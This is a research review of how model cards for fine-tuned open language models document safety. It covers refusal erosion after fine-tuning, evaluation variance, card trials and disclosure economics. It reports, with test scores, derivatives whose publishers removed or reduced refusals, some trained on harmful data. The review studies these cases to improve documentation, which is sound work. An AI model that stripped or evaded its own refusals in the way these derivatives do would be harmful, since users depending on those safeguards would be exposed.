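Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can unintentionally weaken those refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which training on ordinary instructions or school maths problems had this effect. The most useful safety information for someone choosing a derivative model is therefore how its safety compares with its base model's.

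*Safety Direction Adapter* counts how often publishers write about this. Its two authors, from a Japanese government research institute, collected 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters made from four small base models (1 to 2 billion parameters) in January 2026. They kept the 1,298 whose cards had keywords about fine-tuning or safety, then had a language model answer four yes-or-no questions about each card.

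| What the card documents | Derivatives | Share of all 2,688 |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 | 39.7% |
| The fine-tuning method | 1,060 | 39.4% |
| The training dataset | 362 | 13.5% |
| Anything about safety aims or measures | 147 | 5.5% |
| All four | 65 | 2.4% |

The share of model cards that included anything on safety ranged from 1.8% for derivatives of a small DeepSeek model to 11.1% for derivatives of Google's Gemma 3. It was somewhat higher for larger models, at 9.7% of 3,353 derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% of 132 derivatives of Qwen3.5 27B.

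The judging model could answer "yes" on safety if a card documented safety-related intentions or measures, even without a test result. A card announcing that a model no longer refuses requests therefore qualified. The authors selected 19 derivatives, small and large, for closer study, and 11 had a safety note. Four of those notes concerned refusals that the publisher had removed or reduced. Two other models, both trained on a dataset of harmful examples, had no note.

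A notice that safeguards have been removed is one of the most useful things a card can contain. But the 147 cards include some with such notices, so fewer than 147 document protections. Probably even fewer report a safety test done after fine-tuning, since stating an aim or a general precaution was enough for a "yes".

The authors then tested 11 of the small derivatives against the chat versions of their base models. The safety score below is the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely, averaged over five sets of requests. A second score is the percentage of harmless requests that it accepted. Both columns give the change from the base model in percentage points, so a negative safety value means the derivative was less safe.

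| Base model | Purpose of the derivative | Safety note on card | Change in safety | Change in acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | Yes | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Calling software functions, model A | No | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Writing code | No | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 | +10.3 |
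| Llama 3.2 1B | Answering without refusals | Yes | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Calling software functions, model B | Yes | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Step-by-step instructions | No | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Competitive programming | No | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Instructions, trained on harmful data | No | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Screening text for other systems | Yes | +0.5 | −23.0 |
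| Qwen3 1.7B | Calling software functions | Yes | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The safety notes did not help predict these results. The model with the largest drop has a card that mentions content safety, and its maker trained it on content-safety data. The Llama derivative that improved had no safety note. On average, the six models with notes scored about the same as their base models and the five without scored 3.7 points lower, but results within both groups varied so widely that the difference means little.

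*Safety Direction Adapter* reports an average safety drop of 4.9 points for the Llama group and an average gain of 0.7 points for the Qwen group. Both averages depend heavily on a single model. The Llama group includes the version of Llama 3.2 1B that Meta released without chat training, which is an ancestor of the chat model rather than a derivative. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. In the Qwen group, the function-calling model gained 18.5 points, while the other three lost an average of 5.2. The function-calling model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of its gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

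Every model in the test also received opening instructions to refuse unsafe requests. This may be why the derivative meant to answer without refusals lost only 1.9 points. It could score differently without those instructions.

The sample is small and was not meant to represent the other derivatives in the census. It was drawn from the better-documented cards and deliberately included models with weakened safeguards, so it cannot be used to estimate how much safety a typical fine-tuned model loses. The results do show that two models with the same parent can differby more than 30 points, so a user could learn little about a particular download from an average.

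### Why repeated safety tests disagree

A publisher's score on a safety test depends partly on chance and partly on how the publisher ran the test. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two collections of general instructions that contained no safety questions. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public safety test, and had another language model judge whether each answer fulfilled the request.

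In the most extreme case, fine-tuning the same model on the same data with the same settings produced one version that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another that fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. All the fine-tuned models did substantially worse than their base models, so the direction of the change was much more consistent than its size.

Scores also varied when the researchers tested one unchanged model five times, and they tended to vary more for fine-tuned models than for base models. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

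Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the test. They fine-tuned four models from the Llama and Qwen families on five datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from four sources. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers to the SORRY-Bench questions but more to another set. A publisher could honestly report either result alone, and readers would reach opposite conclusions.

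The results also depend on the choice of judge. One of the team's judges assessed whether the model had complied with a request, and the other assessed whether the answer was harmful. These assessments can differ because a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless general information. Continued training on general instructions made Llama 3.2 1B's answers less harmful according to the second judge but more compliant according to the first.

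Automatic judges can also label meaningless answers unsafe. After the researchers trained Qwen models on multiple-choice science questions, the models started to answer safety questions with a single letter too, and the judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 7% to 36% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

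For the four datasets with checkable answers, the researchers compared the most accurate version of each fine-tuned model with its base model. The harm rate rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons and fell in five. The two largest increases were the Qwen results with single-letter answers, and eight of the other nine were under three points. Fraser and colleagues, by contrast, found a substantial increase every time. Both results can be correct because the two teams used different training data and their main judges measured different things.

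### What an uploader could honestly report

A simple test is still useful despite these limits. Someone who uploads a model is describing one particular set of weights, so differences between training runs don't matter unless they reuse the score for their next version. But scores can vary when the same weights are tested again, and the uploader can report that variation by running the test several times and giving the lowest and highest scores.

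Comparing a model's score with its base model's is more informative than reporting the score alone, provided that both models get the same questions, settings and judge. An honest report could be as short as this example, which uses invented figures: "In five runs of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0.7, with no system prompt, this model fulfilled 212 to 231 requests per run and its base model fulfilled 88 to 97. The benchmark's own judge scored the answers."

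Small differences need more care because they may be due to chance. In the first section's invented example, a programming model fulfilled 58 of 200 requests for malicious code (29%), and its base model fulfilled 9 (4.5%). With 200 requests, the 29% rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the difference is real. If the counts had been 15 and 9, the publisher could not have concluded that safety had changed.

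The publisher should also read some of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting a measure of coherence alongside the safety score, which would have exposed the single-letter answers. The Qwen results above are a reason to test the model on harmless requests too, since a model can look safer just by refusing more often.

An uploader who has not run any safety tests can say so on the model card. The statement "I have not tested whether this model still refuses harmful requests" is true and specific to the model, and it stops readers from assuming that the base model's scores still apply.

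### Influence from other models

A derivative can also inherit behaviour from a model other than its base if its maker trained it on that model's answers or judgements. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage" and write that publishers rarely disclose it in a standard way, but their figures for the 500 most downloaded models do not cover it.

Names sometimes show where a model's weights or training text came from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the four base models in the census, is a Qwen model further trained on text from DeepSeek's R1. Anyone who fine-tunes it adds a third source. The dataset field for the competitive-programming model in the table above lists a name containing "claude-4.5-opus", which suggests that the text came from Anthropic's Claude. But only 13.5% of the derivatives in the census documented a dataset, and many dataset names don't show who or what wrote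 the text.

There is some evidence that the source of the training text affects safety. In one experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer the training questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harmfulness score was only slightly higher than the base model's, and much lower than after training on the original answers. They conclude that new content does more damage than the process of fine-tuning. By that reasoning, training on another model's answers could also change which requests a model refuses, although the experiment did not test this.

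Uploaders can easily report which model generated their training data if they generated it themselves or used a dataset with a clear description. If the dataset's author did not say where the text came from, the uploader may not know. When a card leaves this out, users cannot tell whether the uploader did not know or chose not to mention it.

### Which facts are missing

The table below lists the seven safety-relevant facts from the first section. The percentages come from different groups of models, so they show roughly how common each fact is but cannot be ranked precisely.

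| Safety-relevant fact | How often publishers report it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, and what the uploader changed | 39% of 2,688 small derivatives documented the fine-tuning method | How many derivatives do not name their base model; the census found models through that field |
| Safety tests after the change | At most about 5.5% of the same derivatives, since this counts any safety aim or measure | How many cards compare the derivative with its base model |
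| Known failures | 2.1% of all cards had substantive risk text in July 2024 | How many of these describe a specific failure |
| Safeguards weakened or removed | Four of 11 safety notes in a hand-picked set | The share of all derivatives with weakened safeguards, and how many of their publishers say so |
| Data sources, including generated text | 13.5% of the small derivatives documented a dataset; the inventory tool found one for 39% of models with over 100 downloads | How many models learned from another model's output without disclosing it |
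| Intended and excluded uses | 28% of 186 popular cards that discussed ethics named out-of-scope uses | The share among ordinary derivatives |
| A contact for reports of problems | One of ten cards gave a direct contact | Any figure from a large sample, and whether anyone answers |

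## Trials in which model cards were added or improved

In laboratory studies, better cards helped some readers explain their choice of model, and in one field trial they may have increased downloads. No published trial appears to have tested whether a better card leads anyone to choose a safer model or prevents harm. Most of the trials were small, and the only one that observed real users measured just downloads.

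### Adding cards to 42 popular models

Liang and colleagues ran the field trial in November 2022. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All 42 were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who was also an author of the paper wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. As controls, the researchers randomly selected 92 other models that met the same conditions and left their pages unchanged.

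They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards went up. Because some models have far more downloads than others, they divided each model's figures by its own earlier average, so that 1.2 means 20% more downloads than before. They then applied difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period:

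Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Tᵢ + β₂Pₜ + β₃(Tᵢ × Pₜ)

Here Yᵢₜ is the scaled downloads of model i in week t. Tᵢ is 1 if the model received a new card and 0 if it was a control. Pₜ is 1 in the weeks after the cards went up and 0 in the weeks before.

- β₀ is the controls' average before the change, which the scaling sets to 1.
- β₁ is the gap between the two groups before the change, which the scaling sets to 0.
- β₂ is the change among the controls.
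- β₃ is the additional change among the models with new cards, and so the estimated effect of a card.

The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Week of upload | 7 November 2022 | 14 November 2022 |
| Models with new cards | 26 | 16 |
| Change in their downloads (95% interval) | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) |
| Change in the controls' downloads | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) | No significant change (p = 0.30) |

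In batch 1, β₃ is 2.2% minus 2.4%, or −0.2 percentage points, so the cards had no detectable effect. In batch 2, the models with new cards gained significantly more than the controls (p = 0.01). Their own increase was 29.0%, but β₃ would be that figure minus the change among the controls, which the paper does not give as a number.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in batch 1, since people download fewer models then, regardless of their cards. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it should have reduced downloads in batch 2 as well. Downloads of the batch 1 controls also rose slightly over the same weeks.

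The small sample is a likelier reason for the disagreement. The interval for batch 2 is five times as wide as the one for batch 1, but having 16 models instead of 26 would make it only about 1.3 times as wide. Downloads in batch 2 must have varied much more, and one or two models whose downloads happened to rise sharply could account for much of the average. Across all 42 models, the simple average is a rise of about 12%, but weighting each batch by its precision gives about 3%. The researchers also do not report choosing at random which models would get new cards, so those models may have differed from the others in other ways. All these figures come from the study's preprint, a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

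Even a clear rise in downloads would not be evidence of safer use. A new card may attract users because it shows them how to run the model, or because its machine-readable fields make the model easier to find with the site's filters. A warning can reduce downloads. If a card reports that a medical model fails on scans of children, a children's hospital should not download the model, but in this trial that good decision would have counted against the card.

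The trial also cannot separate the effect of risk text from the effect of the other several hundred words. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models on Hugging Face have in common, cannot separate these effects either. It measures a card's length and whether the card has links or code, but not whether it explains the model's limits. The researchers searched 18 popular cards for text on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse and found some in 12.

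### Prompting people as they write

Reminders might help people write the limitations and uses sections of a model card, which were the hardest to write according to Hugging Face's user study. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues tested reminders in a small experiment, described in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022). They built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, which data scientists use to keep code and notes in one document. DocML lists the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each section when the user points to its title, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections when the user exports the card.

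Sixteen people who had each shared at least one model before took part. The researchers randomly assigned eight of them to use DocML. In about 40 minutes, each participant improved a poor card for an existing model, then built a new model and updated the card. Three people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, and nobody in the other group did. One of the three described the sensitive data that the model used and its likely impact on two groups of people, and the other two reported that the model used race and ethnicity.

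This result is weakened by a technical fault: according to a footnote, one of the three did not have access to DocML until the end of the second task. Even with that person included, the difference could easily be chance. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, a random split would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

DocML did not lead people to correct more mistakes. The original card contradicted the code in three places, so each group of eight people had 24 chances to fix an error. The DocML group made nine of these fixes and the other group made ten.

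Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told everyone in both groups about model cards. A reminder might have more effect on an uploader who has never heard of model cards, or less on one in a hurry. The task was also easier than reporting on a model's refusals, because participants could see in the data that the model used race.

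### What readers do with a better card

For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) consulted ten experts on the design, then interviewed 20 analysts who use models at work but have no formal training in machine learning. The interviews were about a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative. After reading its ordinary card, almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Part of the trouble was that the information was split between two cards, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned version.

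The researchers then showed the analysts an interactive card, with plainer language, warnings, charts of the model's accuracy for different groups, and a box for trying out sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Everyone saw the ordinary card before the demonstration of the interactive one, so familiarity with the model may explain some of the improvement.

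The new design improved safety information much less. It included ready-made sentences for exploring how the model treats sensitive topics, but only four analysts thought these features could stimulate discussion. One asked about the unintended uses, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Two others objected to more detailed safety guidance because it might give readers a false sense of security. The experts had complained that the ordinary card's ethics text was vague, and two of them wanted the card to state whether anyone had tested the model for bias.

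These studies predate most of the models people use today. The most recent trial appears to be Rao's 2025 study of RiskRAG, a tool that drafts the risk section of a card. RiskRAG searches 2,672 cards with unique risk text and 649 news-based incident reports for those most similar to a given model. GPT-4o then rewrites the retrieved risks as short statements, matches them to four example uses and suggests remedies. Sixteen developers helped design the format. The tool is meant for people who write cards, but the participants in both later studies only read its finished reports.

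In one study, 50 developers wrote an email asking their manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. They rated a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an original model card, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report. On a five-point scale, the report scored 4.08 for clear remedies and 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.08 and 3.40 for the original card. The two did not differ significantly in relevance to the task.

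The other study came closer to measuring a decision. Its 115 participants (38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals) chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. They could change their choice after reading an account of a past incident and both models' risk reports. Each person did this once with RiskRAG and once with the original cards. Three of the paper's authors scored the participants' written reasons. With RiskRAG, developers and designers named more risks, and developers also named more remedies. The media professionals' reasons did not improve significantly.

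Whether the reports changed anyone's decision is less clear. Among developers, 82% switched models after reading RiskRAG and 76% after reading the original cards, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading either report. The drop was larger with RiskRAG, but not significantly, and the incident alone could have lowered their confidence.

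The researchers also paired models of similar quality so that neither choice was right, so the study could not show whether anyone chose better. But it may understate the benefit over a typical card, because the original cards had unusually full risk sections.

### Cards drafted by language models

Other tools draft the whole card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the files and research papers of 48 popular models, but not their existing cards, and had it write a new card for each, citing a source for every statement. A panel of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and the rest typically had one faulty section out of 34. In about 60% of the errors, the draft misreported its source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. About 23% were guesses that the source didn't support.

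Community models would probably fare worse. The researchers chose models whose original cards had at least 1,000 words, and they excluded derivatives. They also found that the most useful input was a research paper, which a hobbyist's fine-tuned model rarely has. One of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, and nobody checked by hand whether the statements the panel marked as wrong were actually wrong.

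A draft could also pass this test while omitting a known problem. Twelve of the machine-written cards had nothing on caveats, compared with three of the 48 originals. An empty section is better than an invented caveat, but the files evidently lacked some of what the developers had written about their models' limits.

Toma and colleagues' other tool is meant only to rearrange existing cards, but its mistakes show how boilerplate gets into them. It ran on an older Gemini model with instructions to add nothing. The researchers still found invented or misread information in 10% of all sections and 31% of ethics sections. In ten cards, the tool filled the ethics section with the template's description of what belongs there. It also added broad claims about safety practices to the card of a DeepSeek chat model.

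Zhang, Li and colleagues (*MetaGAI*, 2026) found a similar weakness in a larger test. They assembled 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets, then had ten language models write cards from the research papers alone. On average, the drafts filled in more than 70% of the expected fields on topics such as model details and performance, but less than 50% on ethics. The researchers had also compared drafts by three smaller models while building the reference cards, and found that the passages on ethics were unusually alike, mostly because the sources contained so little about it.

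The language models in these studies are no longer the best available, and newer ones probably misquote their sources less often. A drafting tool can reduce boilerplate by copying facts already in the files, but if nobody has run a safety test, it can only leave a gap or write something general.

RiskRAG's output falls between these cases because its statements are more specific than "may generate harmful content" but come from what other people wrote about similar models. The researchers tested its search step on popular cards that already had risk sections. With ten similar cards to draw on, it found about 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched one on the developers' lists. Many of the others looked relevant but were missing from the original cards. Some were wrong. For example, one retrieved risk was that a model could create misleading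 images, although that model takes images as input and produces only text.

An uploader could use such a list to decide what to test. If uploaders instead paste it in unedited, more cards will have a full risk section, but no more will report anything that someone has checked. Most risk sections on Hugging Face already duplicate another card's text. If many uploaders use the same drafting tool, paraphrases could replace those duplicates, which would be no more informative and harder for researchers to detect.

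### A trial of what developers build

Nobody appears to have measured how model cards affect which models people choose for real projects, whether companies deploy those models, what safeguards they add, or how much harm results. Harm would be the hardest to measure, because serious incidents are rare and difficult to trace to one download. Researchers could more easily test the safety of what developers build.

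A trial could pay developers to build a homework-help chatbot with one of two open models, chosen from a private copy of a sharing site. Both models would do the task equally well, but earlier tests would have shown that one fulfils many more harmful requests. The researchers would randomly assign each developer to see one of three versions of the two cards:

- The cards have no safety text.
- Each card warns that the model may generate harmful content.
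- Each card gives the model's test result, such as "fulfilled 58 of 200 harmful requests; its base model fulfilled 9".

All three versions would be true, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone. They would then send the same harmful requests to every finished chatbot and count how many exceeded a failure rate set in advance. A developer could pass by choosing the safer model or by adding a filter to the other one, and either would be a sensible response to the card.

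The trial would mainly compare developers shown the general warning with those shown the test result. If half of the chatbots failed in the general-warning group, the trial would need about 170 developers per group, or 510 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% in the test-result group. The site should also record who opened the cards. If the test results made no difference, the researchers could then see whether developers had never opened the cards, which a more prominent notice might fix, or had opened them and chosen the less safe model anyway.

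## Theory of voluntary and required disclosure

Since around 1980, economists have asked whether sellers need a law to make them reveal what they know about their products. If buyers know that a seller has the facts, theory predicts that the seller will disclose almost all of them voluntarily. It predicts far less disclosure when many sellers have never tested their products, which seems to be the usual situation for community models. A rule that requires sellers to disclose only known results can then reduce testing further.

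### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and is not allowed to lie about it, but may leave the box unlabelled. If the label promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

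The argument also works with many sellers. Suppose models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every uploader knows their model's score, and anyone can check it.

1. Readers first assume that a model with no published score is average, at 50. Every uploader with a score above 50 then gains by publishing it.
2. The remaining unpublished scores average 25, so uploaders with scores between 25 and 50 publish too.
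3. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on.

After five rounds, only uploaders with scores below about 3 are still silent. Economists call this process unravelling. Readers can work out the end result without going through the rounds, so Grossman's conclusion holds even for a single seller whom the buyer will never meet again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesperson who has several pieces of data and may withhold any of them but not misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesperson does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. Under these conditions, a disclosure law would not give the buyer any more relevant information.

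### How well the conditions fit community models

Unravelling requires that publishing the facts costs the seller nothing, and that readers can verify the facts, know the seller has them, and are suspicious of silence. None of these conditions fully holds on Hugging Face.

Readers can verify some facts much more easily than others. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. If a model card reports how many requests from a public safety test the model fulfilled, a reader can rerun the test and expect a similar count. The claim "this model is safe" is harder to check, much like the doctor's boast. Claims about training data are also hard to check when the user receives only the model's weights.

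Grossman suggests that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when buyers cannot check the facts, since a seller who knows a product is bad will be reluctant to promise compensation. Community models rarely come with a warranty. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which Chae and colleagues found on 286 of the 500 most downloaded models, both disclaim liability.

Publishing a test result takes an uploader little effort, but the reward may be small too. In theory, disclosing a good result lets a seller charge more. Most community models are free, so their uploaders can hope only for downloads, reputation or paid work. If users avoided models with little safety information, models with more of it should get more downloads, but Chae and colleagues' rough keyword counts showed no such link. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can also lead to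 systematic disclosure of bad news.

Grossman also assumes that all buyers want the same thing. Some users of community models want one that refuses nothing, so an uploader who has removed a model's refusals may advertise that even if no rule requires it.

Whether readers know that the seller has the facts depends on the seller. A person who fine-tunes a model at home may have no safety results to disclose, but large developers clearly have many of the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers know their training data, the safety problems that arose and their internal test results, yet leave much of this undisclosed. Unravelling is therefore incomplete even among well-informed sellers, partly because they want to protect trade secrets and security.

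### When few uploaders have tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has a forecast. The same uncertainty protects an uploader who leaves a bad test result off a model card, because readers cannot tell whether the uploader ran the test.

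Let quality be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a share p of sellers have tested their product. Readers cannot tell which ones. A tested seller publishes any result above some threshold t and hides the rest, so two groups are silent:

- Untested sellers make up a share 1 − p of all sellers, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Tested sellers with results below t make up a share pt, and their average quality is t/2.

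The average quality of all silent sellers is therefore

[(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t]

Readers who reason correctly will value a silent seller's product at this average. A seller whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and hiding it, so the average must equal t. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

p t²/2 + (1 − p) t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). If everyone has tested, t is 0 and the unravelling is complete.

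| Share of sellers who have tested (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of all sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |

When only one seller in ten has tested, almost half of those who have can hide their results with little penalty. Readers value silent products at 0.49, just below the overall average of 0.50, and they are right to, because 95% of silent sellers have no test results to disclose. If readers were more suspicious, they would mostly penalise sellers who had never run a test.

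The first row may be close to the situation on Hugging Face. In the census of small derivatives, at most 5.5% of cards documented anything about safety. If all of those cards had reported test results, the formula would imply that about 11% of uploaders had tested and about half of those had withheld their results. The true share of uploaders who tested is probably lower, because many of those cards did not report a test.

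A reader who finds no safety information in a model card should assume the model is about as safe as a typical fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning usually weakens refusals, that may be considerably less safe than its base model.

Withholding a result is harder when readers can find out who has tested. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold for withholding falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. In the example with 10% tested, suppose that half of readers could see whether an uploader had run a test, and that the uploader's reward depended on readers' average estimate. The threshold would fall from 0.49 to about 0.33. If every reader could see who had tested, unravelling would resume among the tested uploaders.

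### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law could require uploaders to publish any safety results they have. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that such a duty makes testing less worthwhile for sellers, because they can no longer hide a bad result.

The row with half of sellers tested shows the size of the effect. Assume that an uploader's reward equals the quality that readers expect. Without a duty, an untested uploader gets 0.41. One who tests can publish a result above 0.41 and withhold a lower one, which gives an average reward of 0.59, so testing adds 0.17 (calculated from unrounded figures). With a fully enforced duty, readers infer from silence that the uploader has not tested, and they value the model at 0.50. Testing also brings 0.50 on average, because the uploader must publish good and bad results alike. The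 uploader therefore gains nothing by testing, and any expense or effort is a reason to skip it.

Sellers in Polinsky and Shavell's model can also adjust their prices to the test result, so testing still has some value to them when disclosure is required, but less than when it is voluntary. Either rule can be better for society, because required disclosure reveals the bad news that sellers already have, while voluntary disclosure leads more sellers to test and so produces more good news. If demand falls in a straight line as price rises, a seller's gain from testing under required disclosure is exactly half the gain to society, so too few sellers test. An uploader who gives a model away probably captures even less of the benefit.

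Shavell took a more favourable view of the duty in an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). He argued that sellers who may keep silent have too much incentive to gather information, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. In both analyses, a duty to disclose reduces testing, but they differ on whether that is a loss. So few derivatives on Hugging Face are tested that excessive testing is very unlikely to be the problem there.

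A duty to state "not tested" when there are no results would make concealment riskier, because an uploader with a bad result would have to lie rather than leave a section blank. It would also show readers which models nobody had checked. It might not lead to more tests, since readers might treat untested models as average. But Polinsky and Shavell note that sellers often have some idea of their product's risk before testing. Readers could then infer that uploaders who chose not to test expected a worse result than average, which would restore some of the incentive to test.

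Someone would still have to catch false statements. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors cannot establish whether a firm has tested, but that a government can, by demanding documents and testimony. The assumption about government is more realistic for a company than for a hobbyist who ran a test on a home computer and deleted the output.

Requiring firms to run a test removes the cause of the problem. Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could perfectly control how firms gather information, it should also require them to disclose it. In practice, testing requirements are narrow. US bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A required safety test for chat models could similarly miss requests made in other languages or over several turns.

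The case for a duty to test is stronger when the seller can test cheaply. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes a rule that designers of decision-making systems disclose error profiles, which describe the mistakes their systems make. The rule is meant to generate information as well as reveal it. The paper argues that designers are best placed to estimate these errors because they choose the training data and collect performance data. This description fits a company that fine-tunes models for sale better than a student who uploads one experiment.

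If sellers had to pay for all harm, however careful they had been, they would want to warn users of bad results so that users took precautions. If they had to pay only when careless, the problem with testing would remain. Fear of liability can also stop people from disclosing what they know. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect those who report a risk from some of the legal consequences, because developers may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress information.

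### Readers who trust silence

The calculations so far assume that readers draw the right conclusion from a missing fact. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so withholding information was a sensible response to receivers' trust.

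A few trusting readers are enough to stop the unravelling, even if every uploader has tested their model. Suppose a fifth of readers treat a missing score as 50 out of 100, while the rest work out the true average score of the silent models. If uploaders care about the average reader's estimate, those with scores below about 17 will stay silent. If half the readers are trusting, the threshold rises to about 33.

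People who download models seldom learn whether an uploader had a bad result, so they get little of the feedback that might make them warier. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. On a model card, a visible line reading "no safety results provided" would make the omission clearer than a missing section would, though readers would still need to know whether the uploader had tested.

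### Why required text becomes generic

Rules that require a general account of risks give sellers a reason to write too much. Grossman described this in 1981 for companies issuing new shares, which must disclose everything material to a buyer. If something later goes wrong, buyers can sue and claim that the company left out a relevant fact. Companies anticipate this and disclose an enormous amount of information, some of it irrelevant. Readers then have to search through it, and there may be so much noise that they can no longer tell good companies from bad ones.

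Suppose, using invented figures, that an uploader would owe €1,000 for leaving out a risk that later causes harm, and that pasting in a stock warning takes €0.10 worth of time. The uploader would then save money on average by including every risk with a probability above 1 in 10,000. The uploader faces no penalty for irrelevant warnings, but other people have to spend time reading them.

To replace a stock sentence such as "may generate harmful content" with a failure rate, an uploader has to run a test and might get an embarrassing result. If a rule accepts either sentence, most uploaders will choose the stock one. Copying it from another card also keeps them from being singled out for unusual wording.

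Uploaders of community model cards rarely face a penalty for omitting information, and many leave the template untouched, as one would expect without enforcement. Penalties for omissions could lead uploaders to replace the placeholders with boilerplate, which would make the cards look more complete without making them more informative. The risk warnings in US company reports offer a large-scale test of this prediction, and drug labels show what can happen when a regulator approves the wording.

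Grossman thought that buyers who need only a few specific facts can ask for them and treat a refusal as bad news, and that lawmakers impose general duties to disclose for products such as houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer does not know what to ask. Community models partly fit both cases. A rule can require disclosure of the base model or the result of a particular safety test, but it cannot list every way in which a model might fail.

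### Whether mandated disclosure works

The best-known general case against disclosure laws is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argue that mandated disclosure is one of the most common and least successful forms of regulation. For it to work, lawmakers must choose the right facts, sellers must present them properly, and readers must notice, understand and use them. A failure at any stage can make the disclosure useless. If half of a model's users opened its card, half of those read the risk section, half of those understood it and half of those acted on it, the disclosure would affect one user in 16.

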